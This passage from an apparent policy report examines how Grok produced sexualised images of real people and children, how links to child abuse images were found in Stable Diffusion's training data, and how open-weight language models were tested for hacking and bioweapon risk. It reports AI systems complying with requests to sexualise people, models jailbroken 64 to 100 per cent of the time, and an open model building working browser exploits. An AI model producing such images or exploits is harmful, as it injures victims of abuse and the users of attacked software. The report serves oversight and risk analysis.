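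CCDH's estimate for children rests on 101 images in its sample, each representing about 230 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the period. Even if CCDH classified every image correctly, sampling error means the true number could plausibly be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that about 29 per cent of the sampled images of children were still on X on 15 January.

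### The restrictions and who could still pay

On 3 January X's safety account threatened to suspend users and report them to the police if they prompted Grok to make illegal material. It announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Three days later Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that engagement was the highest in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

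On 8 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of pictures, but everyone who could still make them was now paying X. On 14 January, X said it would stop the account from editing real people into revealing clothes such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

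Neither restriction covered Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes child abuse material, had already linked the app to sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Restricting only the account on X may have moved some of the abuse to places where outsiders cannot count it.

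The Grok account on X also remained unsafe. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) studied it from 19 February to 27 March, after both restrictions, in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. They used ten research accounts to collect recent conversations from Grok's public replies page at random times. In 50,041 of these conversations, Grok had produced an image they could still examine. An AI model flagged 2,643 of those conversations as likely abuse, and one person reviewed each.

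In 1,526 conversations, or 3.05 per cent, a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. Excluding the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94 per cent. Comparing these figures with CCDH's 65 per cent would exaggerate the improvement, because CCDH counted any picture of someone in swimwear, whatever the user had asked for. Fontana and colleagues had no comparable sample from before the restrictions.

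Their results suggest two faults in X's approach. First, X may have blocked the requests that had made headlines and missed similar ones. Only 5 per cent of the abusive conversations involved a change into swimwear, while 54 per cent involved other or broader changes to a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit. Second, nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases. Since X had limited the feature to subscribers, it presumably had their payment details. It could easily have closed those nine accounts, though some of the users might have come back under other names.

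Fontana and colleagues had first asked X for data through the channel that EU law provides for researchers. X refused, so they collected the conversations in a way that probably broke X's rules. AlgorithmWatch says X also blocked its research into sexualised images (Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*). X published its new recommendation code that same January, but the code could not show how often Grok undressed people.

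### xAI's defence

xAI has marketed Grok from the outset as willing to answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". Other chatbots do refuse harmless requests, and Altman's case for giving adults more freedom in ChatGPT applies to Grok too. Musk called the British government's response censorship, a danger that people should take seriously when a government threatens to block a social network.

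But the argument from adult freedom does not cover a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered, because she has not chosen anything. xAI agrees, at least in principle, and said in November 2026 that explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok. It blamed "bad actors" for finding ways to misuse the tool and said it had acted promptly to tighten its protections.

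In July xAI had sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man facing criminal charges of sexually exploiting minors, for allegedly using Grok to make child abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that this was apparently the first time an AI company had sued a user over its own system's output. Users who deliberately evade safeguards deserve much of the blame, but Grok also complied with many simple, public requests on X. Reuters found that Grok sexualised people even when users told it the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

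It is harder to know whether xAI wanted the attention. Vergnolle cites a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. Bier's post shows that X had strong traffic in January, but not that anyone planned it.

### Regulators and courts

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, after several other governments had intervened. It can fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block the site in Britain. X announced the limits on editing images of real people on 14 January. Ofcom found in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), so the investigation covers Grok on X but not the separate Grok app.

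By mid-October Ofcom had reached no finding on the images. While using its legal powers to gather evidence, however, it had also discovered that accounts that had not verified their age could see pornography on X in some circumstances. X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The fix was probably easy, but Ofcom was an outside body that could demand information and threaten a fine.

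The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and publish the results. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A separate EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect the same week.

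On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued X, xAI and other Musk companies under consumer protection law. By then xAI had become part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and changed its name to SpaceX Super Intelligence. Virginia alleges that the companies left out safeguards that most large AI developers use, and that limiting Grok's image generation to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable". It is asking for $2,500 per wilful violation (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Neither state's case has reached a judgment.

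### What prompted each correction

| Episode | What outsiders could see | What the company changed | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk and Trump, February 2025 | The instruction itself | Removed the instruction | Users who found it |
| South Africa, May 2025 | Grok's replies | Tightened reviews and published its prompts | Ridicule and press coverage |
| Antisemitism, July 2025 | Grok's posts and one suspicious line | Deleted the line and disabled old code | Public anger |
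| Sexualised images, January 2026 | The images and the safety rules | Charged for access, then limited editing | Public anger and threats from governments |
| Age checks on X, 2026 | Little, until Ofcom investigated | Closed the gap | A regulator with legal powers |

Outside inspection of a prompt led directly to a correction only once, in February 2025, when xAI could fix the problem by deleting an embarrassing sentence. xAI had more to lose by limiting the images, which were bringing X record traffic. As in the launch calculations above, it needed outside pressure to make refusing the worse option. That pressure came in January from public anger and government threats, which arrived within days of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. The first restriction came after the French government had called some of the images "clearly illegal" but before Ofcom opened its formal investigation.

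Anyone who disliked the instruction to assume good intent could have written a better one in a few minutes, but only xAI could have put it into use, because Grok is a hosted model. Downloading Grok-1 and adding stricter rules would have made one private copy safer but would not have protected anyone on X.

The published prompts may still influence xAI through the courts. Virginia quotes the passages about good intent and the word "girl" as evidence that the company chose weak safeguards. Without publication, the state might have needed a leak or a court order to get the prompts, as New Mexico did with Meta's internal emails. This makes published prompts more useful to the public but also gives other companies a reason to keep theirs secret.

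## Stable Diffusion: sexual deepfakes from an openly released image generator

xAI could limit Grok's image tools whenever it chose, but nobody has had that power over Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download from August 2022. Its developers disclosed their training data, and outsiders later found links to images of child sexual abuse in it. But the developers also released the weights, so people could adapt the model to make sexual deepfakes (realistic fake pictures of real people).

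### The August 2022 release

Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser developed Stable Diffusion with other researchers, and the London company Stability AI launched it. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the public received the weights, the code and a model card, which described how the model was trained and which uses to avoid. Anyone with a good graphics card could run the model at home. Stability AI also offered a hosted version, DreamStudio, for people who wanted faster results.

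The company said it had worked on a "safe and ethical release" with Hugging Face's legal, ethics and technology teams. This work produced a licence that forbade harmful uses and a filter that removed unwanted pictures. The filter was on by default, but users could adjust it, and anyone with a private copy could turn it off.

The developers were more cautious in the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, issued under the name of their university research group, CompVis. They wrote that they intended the model for research only, and warned that the dataset they had used, LAION-5B, contained adult material and was "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms". Yet the licence allowed commercial use. The developers had therefore noticed part of the danger before the launch and left users to deal with it. Their list of misuses, copied from the model card of another image generator,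 included impersonating people without their consent, but its entry on sexual content mentioned only the consent of people who might see the pictures.

OpenAI had released a comparable generator, DALL-E 2, four months earlier as a hosted model. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists the protections OpenAI reported: filtering sexual images out of the training data, blocking explicit requests and celebrities' names, checking the generated images and suspending suspicious users. Researchers later got some sexual images past these checks, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people. Hosting alone cannot explain this, since Grok was also hosted and people did use it that way. But OpenAI used the control that hosting gave it from the start.

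### A licence that nobody enforced

The licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), gave users free and irrevocable permission to copy, change and share Stable Diffusion if they obeyed its restrictions. It banned using the model to break the law, exploit minors or harass others, for example, and anyone who passed the model on had to impose the same restrictions on the next user. The developers reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but they had no practical way of doing this with private copies.

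Legal scholars Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that companies had suspended some accounts but no developer had sued to enforce its terms of use. They considered intimate images made with models like Stable Diffusion a perfect test case. Tracking down offenders costs money, and the legal basis for suing them is weak. A copyright licence depends on the developer owning a copyright, and a court might decide that model weights are purely functional and do not qualify. A contract binds only the people who made it with the company. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) adds that the restrictions may not extend to other software that takes inputs from the model.

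Developers who build on restricted models seldom pass the restrictions on. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced nearly 7,000 models into about 136,000 software projects. When a model's licence restricted its use, the project kept that type of licence in only 0.4 per cent of cases. Some of these projects may have a defence, since a program that only fetches a model when it runs is arguably not redistributing it. But someone who reads only the project's own licence will not learn of the restrictions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found licences that restrict use on 12.1 per cent of Hugging Face models, against 61.5 per cent with ordinary open-source licences.

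Public authorities have been more willing to go to court. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that used adapted open models to make intimate images. Henderson and Lemley would rather legislators decided which uses to forbid, partly because companies also write terms that hinder competitors and honest researchers. xAI, which sued a user over abuse images in 2026, had the advantage of dealing directly with Grok's users.

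### How Stanford checked the training data

LAION, a German non-profit, had built LAION-5B from a wide crawl of the web. The dataset is an index of about 5.8 billion links to images, with their captions and an automatic estimate of how likely each image is to be sexual. Developers download the images from these links to train models. Stability AI funded the dataset's development, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

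David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began examining the index in about September 2023, after a tip. American law barred his team from viewing suspected abuse images, so he needed a method that did not involve looking at them. He described it in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

1. He selected links that LAION's own software had rated as most likely to be sexual.
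2. He sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images.
3. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view such material, checked the matches.
4. He searched the index for images with similar content and sent those to PhotoDNA as well.
5. He ran images that PhotoDNA did not recognise through software that looks for new abuse material, and the Canadian centre checked the likeliest ones.
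6. He compared fingerprints already in the index with a list held by America's National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported 3,226 suspected child sexual abuse images, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008. The confirmed images were only about one in 5.8 million in the dataset, but some appeared repeatedly, which could make a model more likely to produce pictures resembling a particular victim. The count was too low because about 30 per cent of the links Thiel checked no longer worked. He guessed that the true number might be two to five times what he had found.

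Openness made this discovery possible, but it did not make it quick. In 2021 a LAION engineer wrote in a public chat that the team had tried to remove such links but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious caption to Hugging Face, and one of the dataset's engineers replied seven months later. A proper check required access to PhotoDNA and a partner who could lawfully view the results, and most people who could download the index had neither.

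### Cleaning the index

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. It could not delete the links to abuse images and publish the rest, because anyone could have identified the deleted links by comparing the old and new versions.

LAION (2024) describes how it solved this problem. It compared the index with about 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with others from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. It also removed tens of millions of other links, so that comparing the old and new indexes would not reveal the illegal ones. On 30 August 2024 it released the cleaned index, Re-LAION-5B, in two versions. The stricter version leaves out 176 million links, including most of those to sexual images.

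LAION calls 2,236 links an upper bound, since many of them were probably dead, and says the figure refutes estimates of many thousands. This is too confident, because the matching could find only images that LAION's partners already knew about. It also relied on exact fingerprints, which change if someone alters a picture even slightly.

LAION has a stronger complaint that it learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist, one day before publication. Researchers who find a security flaw usually warn the organisation responsible first, so that it can act. The Stanford Internet Observatory had meanwhile reported the links to the American and Canadian child protection centres, according to its *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

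### Would a closed dataset have allowed the same discovery?

Thiel told Hendrix that he could do this analysis only because the developers had been open about their training data. Outsiders could not have checked DALL-E 2's data this way. Testing the finished model would not have shown whether its training data included sexual images of children, because a model can combine what it learned from sexual images of adults with what it learned from ordinary pictures of children.

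A company can still examine its own data. Google's researchers did this with LAION-400M, an earlier LAION dataset they had used to train the image generator Imagen. They found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and judged it unfit for public use. Google told 404 Media that it never released that version of Imagen. The internal check seems to have worked before launch, but the public depended on Google to run it and act on the results.

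In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported finding several abuse images in another public dataset, NudeNet, which researchers use to build nudity-detection software (*Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*). A company might conclude from these cases that it is safer to disclose nothing. Thiel noticed that newer versions of Stable Diffusion came with less information about their training. He wants closed datasets to be open to audit too, which would make secrecy less attractive.

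### Why the models stayed in use

Cleaning the index did not change any existing model. Training an image generator of this kind involves adding noise to pictures and adjusting the model's weights until it can remove the noise. The model does not use the pictures after training, so deleting links to them leaves its weights unchanged.

Removing the abuse images before training might not have helped much either. Thiel's report concluded that these images probably influenced what the models produced, but that a model could also make such images by combining the concepts of children and sexual activity. To prevent this, the developers would have had to leave out most of the sexual images or most of the images of children.

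Stability AI responded to the report by saying that it had trained its models on a filtered part of LAION-5B, and that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5. But for the first four versions, the model card mentions filters only for image size, visual appeal and watermarks, not for sexual content.

Thiel recommended that websites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 unless the models had extra safety measures. About a year later, people were still downloading the basic version 1.5 from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025).

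### Counting the harm

Hawkins and colleagues mainly studied variants that users had fine-tuned to depict a particular person. By December 2024 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, hosted 34,439 variants labelled "Celebrity", and people had downloaded them about 14.9 million times. Some of the people depicted were hardly famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers looked more closely at about 2,000 variants of Stable Diffusion and a newer open-weight model, Flux, and found that 96 per cent depicted women.

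These figures do not show how many sexual images people made. A single download might lead to thousands of images or none, and the researchers generated none. Uploaders had labelled 14.5 per cent of the celebrity variants "sexy" and far fewer "nude", but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such labels. The study also missed variants that people kept private. Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind at the time, so he may have had an interest in criticising open competitors, although the labels and download figures came from Civitai.

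Kamachee and colleagues cite several broader counts, which the table compares with this one.

| Source of the count | Result | Can it separate open from hosted models? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | 34,439 celebrity variants, with 14.9 million downloads | Yes, it covers only downloadable models |
| Graphika, a firm that studies online networks | 24 million visitors to 34 services for making fake intimate images in September 2023 | No |
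| National Center for Missing and Exploited Children | 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024 | No, and some concern text such as grooming guides |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 13 realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse found in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025 | No |

In January 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation reported its result as a rise of 26,362 per cent. The percentage is so large mainly because the foundation had found few videos in 2024, but 3,440 is still a serious number. The count includes only videos the foundation discovered, so better detection may explain part of the increase.

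Open and hosted models are also hard to separate, because a website that undresses people in photographs is a hosted service to its customers but may run an adapted open model. Kamachee and colleagues attribute the surge in fake intimate images mainly to a few open-weight models with weak safeguards. This is plausible, given how many variants people share, but a study of sites where people exchange downloadable models will miss abuse of hosted models such as Grok.

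### Filters, site rules, payments and criminal law

Filtering training data can do little once people have an unfiltered model. Stability AI filtered the data for later versions of Stable Diffusion more strictly, but many users disliked the results, and version 1.5 remained the most popular model for explicit images.

Video generators give developers another chance to limit sexual misuse. In October 2025 Kamachee and colleagues compared ten families of open-weight video generators by searching for variants on Civitai and a site that archives its content. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 41 per cent of the ordinary results and 62 per cent of the sexual ones. Mochi 1 accounted for 14 per cent of the ordinary results but less than 1 per cent of the sexual ones. An open model can therefore be popular without attracting much sexual use, although these figures do not show whether safeguards, quality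 or running costs explain the difference.

Sites that host variants can also refuse them. Hugging Face already prohibited content that depicted people without their consent, but Hawkins and colleagues still found almost 200 such variants there. Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people from its pages but allowed models that could make them. It was stricter about children: it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images, and the researchers found no variants designed to make realistic pictures of minors. A site can evidently enforce a rule if it looks for violations before anyone complains. Closing a few accounts might also have helped, since one Civitai user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity variants.

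In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people to satisfy payment companies that objected to its content. New laws were also approaching. Payment companies can put pressure on a site much faster than a developer can enforce a licence, because a site that cannot charge its customers soon runs out of money. But people had already copied many of the models, and the archive that Kamachee and colleagues searched exists to evade Civitai's moderation. There is no comparable count from after the ban, so it is hard to say how much abuse it prevented.

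Criminal law can apply to someone who uses a private copy of the model. In May 2025 the United States made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain passed a law the same year that makes creating such images an offence, even if nobody shares them. In early 2025, police had already arrested dozens of people in an international group that exchanged AI-made child abuse images. But police usually have to find the images before they can find the person who made them, so they often act after the victim has suffered. There is little evidence yet of how many people these laws deter.

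### Open data without open weights

Stanford needed the open index to make its discovery, but much of the later abuse depended on the downloadable weights. A company could publish its index, or let child protection organisations inspect it, while keeping the model on its own servers. If outsiders found a fault in the data, the company could then withdraw the model and train a new one.

This arrangement would give up the benefits of open weights. The company might also ignore what outsiders found. xAI, for example, left its published rule about images of young women in place. Somebody would have to check the index before publication, because copies of it would be as hard to recall as copies of a model.

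A check before training would have helped most, because bad links were still easy to delete then. Thiel completed his check in about four months, and the developers of Stable Diffusion could have asked child protection organisations for something similar. Leaving sexual images out of the training data would also have reduced the danger of deepfakes. Thiel blamed the failure partly on competition, saying that companies had "effectively rushed to market" many such products, according to Fortune (2023). DALL-E 2 was already available, and a delay of a few months would have reduced Stability AI's early lead among open models. The check came 16 months after the release, when millions of people already had copies of the model.

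## Open-weight language models: protections built in before release

Stable Diffusion's developers left safety largely to whoever downloaded the model, and could not repair the copies afterwards. Companies that release open-weight language models can't fix downloaded copies either, so some now build in protections before release. OpenAI fine-tuned one of its own models on harmful tasks to see how dangerous it could become. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from a model's training data. These measures have become more important as open-weight models have narrowed their lag behind the best closed models to only a few months.

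### OpenAI's changing policy on openness

In December 2015 OpenAI's founders announced that they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. A month later one of them, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Elon Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. Sutskever thought it "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing it would help with recruitment in the short term. Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit. The emails weaken Musk's complaint that OpenAI betrayed its founding promise by closing its models, but they also show that the founders had promised the public more openness than they expected to maintain.

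In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a short passage with several plausible paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it first released only a small version. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This staged release gave OpenAI nine months to watch how people used the weaker versions. But two recent graduates had published their own replica of the full model in August, so OpenAI could not have held it back much longer.

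OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private and in 2020 began selling access through an API. It said this would pay for research, suit customers who could not run such a large model, and let the company cut off harmful users. With GPT-4, in March 2023, it also withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition as well as safety. Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI's earlier openness had been a mistake.

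DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a strong open-weight model, in January 2025. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. In July he postponed OpenAI's open-weight release for more safety tests, because the company could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version on 5 August, under a licence much less restrictive than Llama's. With these models, OpenAI could win customers who wanted to run AI on their own machines while keeping its strongest models closed.

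OpenAI's safety reasons have usually supported choices that also suited it commercially. Those reasons may still have been sincere, and hosting its own models did let the company withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o update. But this history doesn't show which OpenAI would have put first if safety and commercial interest had conflicted. In August 2026, Brockman warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Such models endanger the public, and they also compete with OpenAI's paid products.

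### Testing gpt-oss as an attacker would

People who have a model's weights can often easily undo its training to refuse dangerous requests, as the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A developer that tests the model only with this training in place may therefore badly underestimate what others could do with it.

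OpenAI tried to measure the worst case. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call their method malicious fine-tuning. They made two kinds of dangerous gpt-oss and kept both private:

- For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web.
- For hacking, they trained it to solve "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

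Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below "High" in both areas. High is the level at which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, examined the tests and agreed that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High.

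OpenAI also tested whether gpt-oss would make open models much more capable in biology. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do, and reported that the results contributed to the decision to release it.

This was a demanding test, because few attackers in 2025 could have matched OpenAI's training tools. But the result covers only what people could do with gpt-oss at that time, and the weights will stay in circulation as fine-tuning methods improve and people connect the model to better software.

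### Marginal risk, step by step

OpenAI was estimating marginal risk when it compared gpt-oss with other open models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method for doing this, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps. An experiment from October 2026 is a good example.

The developers of the web browser Firefox publish security fixes in its code before the update reaches users. An attacker can study a fix to find the flaw, then attack people who don't have the update yet. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave this task to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. It built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 of computing each. The attacks could have stolen files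 and saved passwords from a user who merely loaded a malicious web page.

| Step | Applied to the Firefox attack |
|---|---|
| 1. Specify the threat | A criminal uses a downloaded model to attack Firefox users who are waiting for a fix |
| 2. Assess the risk without open models | Experts could already do this by hand, and others might use a hosted model |
| 3. Assess existing defences | Firefox sends out updates, but only after a delay |
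| 4. Find evidence of the added risk | GLM-5.3 succeeded with six versions, at a price many criminals could afford |
| 5. Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against | Firefox could shorten the delay, but every other product with the same weakness would need its own remedy |
| 6. State the uncertainties | The experiment does not show how many criminals would try this, or how many would manage without an open model |

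A demonstration that an open model can build an attack is alarming, but establishing marginal risk also requires comparing the model with the alternatives, a step that is easy to neglect. Kapoor and colleagues found that the research available in 2024 was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models in areas such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and that researchers disagreed partly because they had studied different steps of risk assessment and made different assumptions.

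Their finding described the evidence at the time and is now out of date for hacking. By late 2026, government tests and the Firefox experiment had provided plenty of evidence for the fourth step. There is still little evidence on what attackers would do without open models.

### How far open models trail on hacking

In July 2026, AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. One simulation required a 32-step attack on a company's computers, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the simulated attack, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months between open and closed models.

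The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result when it compared GLM-5.2's hacking ability with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind on hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, based the estimate on GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open model at the time. The estimate does not necessarily mean the gap had widened since July, because Epoch AI used different tests. The gap in general ability may be smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December.

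Defenders can use these months to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, only to selected organisations so they could secure their software first. These organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Z.AI also held back GLM-5.3's weights, but only for two weeks of safety tests with security companies.

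Anthropic's precaution gave defenders only months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's open-weight model matched Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks. AISI thought the gap between open and closed models had stayed roughly the same. But the danger can still grow if the gap holds steady, because the models anyone can download keep getting more powerful.

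The safeguards of open models have not kept pace with their capabilities. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from such a comparison, but others have found similar results. AISI reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI.

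### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals are now using open-weight models. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers take software that security professionals wrote to test their own defences and connect it to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide access to hosted models without the developer's permission. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October.

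Attackers using AI exploited familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten password key, faster, more cheaply and more thoroughly than people could. The NCSC did not find that AI had given them new methods. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect. According to the NCSC, ordinary good security could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This is more encouraging for a well-run bank than for a small charity that has postponed updates for years and was previously too unimportant to attack.

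These findings show that open models contribute to real attacks, but not how much harm they add. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used open models and how many bought resold access. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with open models, and would have carried out 70 of them anyway through resellers. The marginal harm of open release is 30 attacks. If companies with closed models shut down most of the resellers, and only 20 of the attacks could have happened without open models, the marginal harm rises to 80. Better protection of hosted models would therefore increase the marginal harm of open release.

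Some supporters of open models have been reconsidering. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has long argued for openness, published *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He thought AI's cyber risks began to materialise that month, but he also pointed to the growing effort to find and repair flaws. A rise in disclosures is partly good news, since developers can repair only the flaws they know about.

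### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Removing a model's refusals cannot expose dangerous knowledge that the model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this idea on knowledge about biological weapons. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For some, they first used automatic filters to remove training texts that might help someone make a biological weapon. They then acted as attackers and fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing subject.

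The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats. Protections added to finished models had usually failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the conversation or let them search for it, so filtering protects less when the information is easy to find. The models were also small by 2026 standards, and a larger one might work out more of the missing information.

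Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it built by training Kimi K3 further. It published the model's weights in November 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became steadily better at hacking during this training, although Moonshot had not intended it to. The company traced the improvement to writing about security in the general training data and to security exercises among the tasks the model practised. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

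Moonshot then tested the effect of these cuts using recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, including the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to find a way to run its own commands. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts. The released version solved 81 per cent. K3 had solved 33.3 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

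Without filtering, the further training would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. An attacker with a private copy can also keep trying. If all the tasks were equally hard and every attempt independent, the unfiltered model would succeed on about 54 per cent of attempts and the filtered one on about 43 per cent. The filtered model would then need four or five attempts to match what the unfiltered model did in three. But the filtered model might never solve some tasks, in which case this calculation understates the effect of filtering.

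Filtering seemed to work much better for biology than for hacking, probably partly because a model can be an excellent programmer without knowing how to grow a virus, whereas finding a flaw in a program and fixing it require much the same skills. Moonshot also began filtering late, so K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. The two experiments also used different measures, and Moonshot did not report whether an attacker could restore the lost ability by fine-tuning.

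Moonshot's product goal probably limited how much it was willing to remove. Coding is one of the main reasons customers pay for K3.1 Pro, and removing more would probably have weakened that ability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, the model scored 65.7 per cent, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. Moonshot chose a fix that kept the model competitive, much as the firm in the launch arithmetic accepted the cheap fix and refused the expensive one.

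Moonshot said it did not want open weights to extend the limits of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro still trailed closed models that had been public for at least three months. In Moonshot's own tests, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash also scored higher, at 85.7 per cent. The marginal risk of K3.1 Pro may therefore have been small. But this standard loosens whenever a competitor releases a more capable model, and Moonshot met it even though the score of its own open models had risen from 33 to 81 per cent in a single release.

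### What open weights offer

The Firefox experiment depended on an open model. Ament and colleagues could give GLM-5.3 a realistic attack to carry out and publish the result as a warning, whereas a company with a closed model might have blocked their requests or suspended their accounts. AISI also uses open weights for some of its safety research, including work by a team that studies what happens inside models.

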